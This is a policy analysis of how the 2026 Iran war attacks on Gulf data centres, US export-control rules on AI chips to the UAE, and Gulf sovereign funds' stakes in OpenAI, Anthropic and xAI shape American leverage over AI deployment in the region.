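War broke out between the United States and Iran in February 2026, and Iran soon began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the UAE and started a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). By the end of the month Iran had damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, interrupting some banking services. Amazon's cloud in the region was still not fully working in September.

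Iran chose these targets deliberately. In March its Revolutionary Guards declared American technology companies' facilities in the Gulf "legitimate military targets". Alhurra links the declaration to the US military's acknowledged use of Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's Maven system in the war. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

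The UAE then began to revise its plans. Reuters' sources said the 5-gigawatt campus, originally planned as a single site of 26 square kilometres, would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would stay at the original site and be protected against air attack. Officials are also considering underground buildings, sites inside mountains for military data, and missile interceptors. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

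An underground shelter for one average data centre might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers, according to Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, which got its prices from a company that builds bunkers. Stargate UAE's first phase puts 200 megawatts in two buildings, so a gigawatt would take about ten. Ten shelters would cost $2 billion, or 7 per cent of the project's $30 billion. The true figure would be higher because AI buildings are larger than average, but the project would still be affordable.

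The Middle East Institute, which has received Emirati funding, argues that Iran failed to frighten investors. OpenAI's November agreements and the finished buildings support that view for the UAE. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that analysts expect the UAE to keep building but some customers to store data in Europe as well.

Spreading the campus out protects it from missiles but makes the other safeguards harder to enforce. A dozen smaller sites, some of them in mountains beside military data, would need more American staff than a single site with one set of inspectors and one perimeter, and a host could more easily restrict access to some of them on national security grounds. The attacks also gave both governments a reason to stay close, which helps the partnership but makes Washington less likely to punish a breach.

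### The November 2026 rule in the Gulf

BIS's rule of 19 November, which was mainly about chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, affected the Gulf states in different ways. Morrison Foerster explains that it restored the older licence requirements for several country groups, including the group for missile-technology concerns, which contains Saudi Arabia and Qatar. BIS had already been enforcing licences there under informal guidance, so Humain's position changed little in practice, except that it can now rely on a regulation instead of a promise about enforcement.

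The UAE already had its own list, but the July rule made clear that a place on it does not override separate controls on how a customer uses the chips. The November rule adds such a control. G42 can therefore buy as many chips as it likes without a licence, but its supplier should need one if it knows that G42 will rent more than the permitted amount of computing power to Alibaba. BIS said its purpose was to stop Chinese companies getting round the chip controls through third countries. It did not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia among the five countries with new licence requirements, but the restriction on Chinese customers applies to both.

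This makes the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China partly enforceable under American law. Before November, a G42 contract with Alibaba might have broken an agreement between governments, and Washington would have responded with a diplomatic complaint or by withholding future chips. Now the American supplier could face penalties as well.

### When conditions work

G42 made most of its concessions to Washington before it received the goods. It dropped Huawei and sold its shares in Chinese companies when it had few licences and wanted many. American officials could also check these concessions, because Huawei servers are visible and share sales leave records. The same deals included promises about future conduct, such as never letting a Chinese engineer near a system, which are much harder to check.

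The conditions have loosened as the relationship has grown. Microsoft needed a licence for a stated number of chips, and G42 later had a ceiling of 35,000. By July 2026 neither had a limit. BIS would probably not have agreed to remove the limits if it had found a serious breach, so their removal is some evidence that G42 kept its word, though not strong evidence, because BIS was also rewarding the UAE for its help in the war.

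June Park of Singapore Management University told Alhurra that what the United States can compel countries to do differs from what they can do, and described the Gulf's approach as hedging. On this view, Abu Dhabi has given up the Chinese products that jeopardized its access to American chips and kept the Chinese investments that don't. Such a partner can be a reasonable customer, as long as Washington remembers that it judges each tie by its consequences.

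The same method would not work on China, which would refuse to let OpenAI and Oracle run a data centre for its ministries. G42 accepted American operators, inspections and limits on its suppliers because the UAE could not build the technology itself. China has its own models, is trying to replace American chips, and turned away H200s that the US was ready to sell.

Washington's power over the UAE also depends on its willingness to use it. Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI now have billions of dollars of business in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE has promised to invest far more than that in the United States. Those companies would lobby against a cut-off, as Nvidia lobbied for sales to China. BIS must decide by 6 April 2027 whether to extend G42's approval. It could then ask for what the July rule left out, such as a security standard for model weights and regular reports on customers. If it extends the approval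 without these terms, Washington will have given up its best opportunity to set them.

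## Gulf money in American AI companies

The Emirati officials and companies that buy American chips and models also buy shares in the developers. Most of this money goes through MGX, an AI investment firm that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, also chairs MGX, and Mubadala and G42 are its founding partners, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026). MGX owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Owning shares doesn't let MGX download a model, but a developer that hopes for more of its money may find it hard to refuse when Abu Dhabi asks to buy something else.

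### The stakes

| Investor | Company | Date | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala (UAE), through a subsidiary | Anthropic | March 2024 | About $500 million of existing shares |
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | October 2024 | Part of a $6.6 billion round |
| MGX, Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding | xAI | December 2024 | Part of a $6 billion round |
| QIA | Anthropic | September 2025 | Part of a $13 billion round |
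| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | February 2026 | $3 billion |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | Part of a $30 billion round |
| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | Part of a $65 billion round |
| UAE funds, including MGX | OpenAI | November 2026 | Reportedly billions, in a round of up to $20 billion |

Most of the funds have not published how much they invested, so the size of a funding round is a poor guide to the size of a fund's stake. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, so xAI's Gulf investors now own a small part of SpaceX, which listed its shares in June.

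The newest deal, an OpenAI funding round, shows most clearly who needs whom. In September OpenAI planned to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, according to the Chinese news item *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* (TMTPost). In early October the UAE funds were discussing a contribution of up to $10 billion. OpenAI then cut the round by at least a third and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. On 31 October EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) named Emirati backers as the expected anchor of the round. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported that investors sent the $11 billion on 6 November and that up to $9 billion more may follow. Bloomberg's sources did not name the investors. TMTPost expected the Emirati group to be the largest, while SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing only hundreds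 of millions.

At that price, $10 billion would buy only 0.8 per cent of OpenAI. But MGX can afford to keep buying. It has raised almost $50 billion, relying on outside investors for the first time, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026).

### What a shareholder gets

Shareholders normally influence a company by electing its directors, but the leading developers give outside investors little power to do this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, which the co-founders hold through their own company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. A fund with 1 per cent of the ordinary voting shares would have about 0.5 per cent of the general vote and could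 help elect only a minority of directors.

Some of Anthropic's largest partners have no votes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) describes a sale of non-voting shares to seven technology companies alongside Anthropic's listing. A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's operating company, and Musk controls SpaceX.

An investor in a private company usually receives regular financial statements and sometimes a budget. A budget could show how much compute the developer plans to buy, which would interest a competitor but would not help anyone build the model. An ordinary share purchase doesn't include weights, source code or access to unreleased models.

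Goodwill is harder to measure. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) found internet records indicating that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. This is weak evidence of a favour, because Anthropic's ownership ban does not apply to Emirati companies, so G42 could have become a customer even if MGX had owned no shares in Anthropic.

### How Washington treats passive stakes

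The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The president can block or reverse a deal on national security grounds. The committee's power over foreign control normally does not cover a foreign investor who holds no more than 10 per cent of the votes and intends only to invest passively. At Anthropic's listing price, a 10 per cent stake would have cost $150 billion.

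A 2018 law extended the committee's power to some smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Such a stake can come under review if it gives the investor a seat on the board, the right to observe board meetings, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology beyond an ordinary vote. Financial information about the company doesn't count as technical. A fund with 0.1 per cent and an observer's seat could therefore face a review, while a fund with 5 per cent and no special rights would not.

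These rules push Gulf funds towards stakes that carry few rights, which is the kind they seem to have taken. The US government also gives them a reason to keep away from China. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster review process for investors from partner countries, on condition that they avoid working with foreign adversaries.

BIS may have accidentally weakened the system in November 2026, when it deleted its control on model weights. The definition of "critical technology" depends partly on the Commerce Control List, so the control probably put any developer with large closed models in the sensitive category. A developer could still qualify on other grounds, such as holding health or financial data on more than a million people.

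CFIUS review also mostly leaves out ordinary business between the two sides. If a fund buys passive shares in an AI company and the fund's sister company signs a contract for hosted models days later, CFIUS would generally have no power over the contract by itself, and export law mostly doesn't cover model access. No agency is responsible for examining the two deals together.

### Anthropic's change of policy

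Anthropic first had to take a position on Gulf money in March 2024, when the administrators of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, were selling its shares in the company to repay customers. FTX had paid $500 million for about 8 per cent of Anthropic in 2021. Several sovereign wealth funds were interested, but Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds, according to a CNBC report summarised in PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*. The founders were not running the sale but could reject buyers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* explains. A subsidiary of Mubadala, a UAE sovereign wealth fund, then became the largest buyer. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE is a democracy, so Anthropic had refused one particular state, not authoritarian money in general.

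In July 2025 Wired obtained a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would enrich "dictators" and was unhappy about it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the line that drew the most attention, in which Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

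Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He still objected to putting large training clusters in the region, because that would give authoritarian governments power over the technology itself. He accepted investment if it was narrow and purely financial. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, reports that Amodei also blamed a "race to the bottom", in which companies gained an advantage by getting closer to Gulf governments. He would have preferred the whole industry to hold back. Since it had not, Anthropic alone would lose out by refusing, much as it does when it turns away Chinese customers who can go to Microsoft.

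Amodei himself identified the main weakness of this position. An investor that might join future rounds has "some soft power", which could make its other requests harder to resist. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of them.

QIA joined Anthropic's funding round two months later, in the same month that the company stopped selling to majority-Chinese-owned groups. MGX invested in February and May 2026. The Intercept thought MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited, but accused Anthropic of a double standard, since the company had just published a paper urging democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The article cites Freedom House's score of 18 out of 100 for the UAE. The charge is a fair criticism of Anthropic's language, because the company had often written about authoritarianism in general. It has less force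 against the policy of refusing Chinese customers, which rests mostly on China's ability to compete with the United States in AI and in war, because the UAE can't compete in either.

In hindsight, Anthropic seems to have needed Gulf money less than Amodei feared. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. The cash also falls far short of the company's spending commitments.

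### What the listing changed

Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, notes that an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies at the time. The shares MGX bought in February, at a valuation of $380 billion, had roughly tripled in value, even after allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between. Amodei had regretted in advance that an authoritarian government would benefit, and the listing greatly increased that benefit.

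Going public also reduced Gulf funds' soft power over Anthropic. The company can now sell shares to anyone, and strong demand at $83 a share suggests that it could easily replace a single Gulf fund. But it has lost its say over who buys. In 2024 its founders could have turned down a Saudi bid for FTX's stake in the company. Today a Saudi fund can buy Anthropic shares through a broker, though its ability to do so in secret is limited because large investment managers must report their American shareholdings every quarter.

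### Money and access in the same deal

In their May 2025 agreement, the US and Emirati governments openly traded access to American chips for Emirati investment. This shows Abu Dhabi's money can buy technology, although Washington set the terms and the agreement mainly concerned chips.

xAI is the clearest case among the companies. When Humain agreed to its data centre deal with xAI in November 2025, the two also planned to make the Grok model available across Saudi Arabia. Three months later Humain invested its $3 billion and presented the investment as an extension of that partnership. A state-owned company thus became xAI's landlord, customer and shareholder in about three months. Neither side has said that one deal was a condition of the other, but they clearly treated the deals as connected.

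The case that OpenAI traded access for investment rests on the timing of its deals and the parties to them. OpenAI signed its four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, after reports that Emirati funds would anchor its new round but before the first money arrived. The signatories included Mubadala, which founded MGX with G42, and a G42 subsidiary. No report describes a trade of shares for access, though. OpenAI had been planning Stargate UAE since 2025 and had taken MGX's money since 2024, so some of these deals were likely to fall close together anyway. The contracts for the shares and services would settle whether there was a trade, but neither is public.

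Anthropic has taken money from the fund MGX in two rounds without, as far as is publicly known, putting its models in an Emirati data centre. This suggests that MGX does not insist on access to a company's models every time it invests.

### Does a small shareholder matter?

Those who regard passive capital as harmless can point out that the funds own a few per cent at most, with few votes and no technical rights. If Anthropic had refused MGX, the money could have gone to its competitors instead. A stake also gives Abu Dhabi a reason to protect the models, since a leak of OpenAI's weights to a Chinese competitor would reduce the value of MGX's shares.

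The best evidence on how investors use informal influence comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six investors and found them divided. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, met the defence secretary and declined to take Anthropic's side. Two other large investors contacted fellow shareholders to look for a solution. The dispute was still unresolved in June, so shareholders far larger than MGX had not persuaded Anthropic to settle quickly. But that dispute was public and concerned the company's stated principles, whereas a fund that wanted a hosted copy of a model would be making a much smaller request, in private, and paying for it.

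This kind of influence depends on how easily the company can replace the money. Suppose OpenAI refused an Emirati request, the funds withdrew, and OpenAI had to sell $20 billion of shares to others at a 5 per cent lower price. Existing shareholders would lose about $1 billion. Hosting an older model in Abu Dhabi costs far less and brings in revenue, so OpenAI would have good reason to agree even if nobody mentioned the shares. Hosting its newest model would be harder to agree to, because a theft could cost OpenAI much more than $1 billion. The example may understate the pressure, since OpenAI had already cut the size and price of its round, and the other known potential investors were offering far less than the Emirati group.

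The argument that investment without control is harmless is therefore stronger for Anthropic after its listing than for OpenAI, which plans to go public in 2027. Until then, Abu Dhabi's money will matter to OpenAI more than the size of the emirate's stake suggests, and the two may also have to agree on which newer models OpenAI will run in the UAE.
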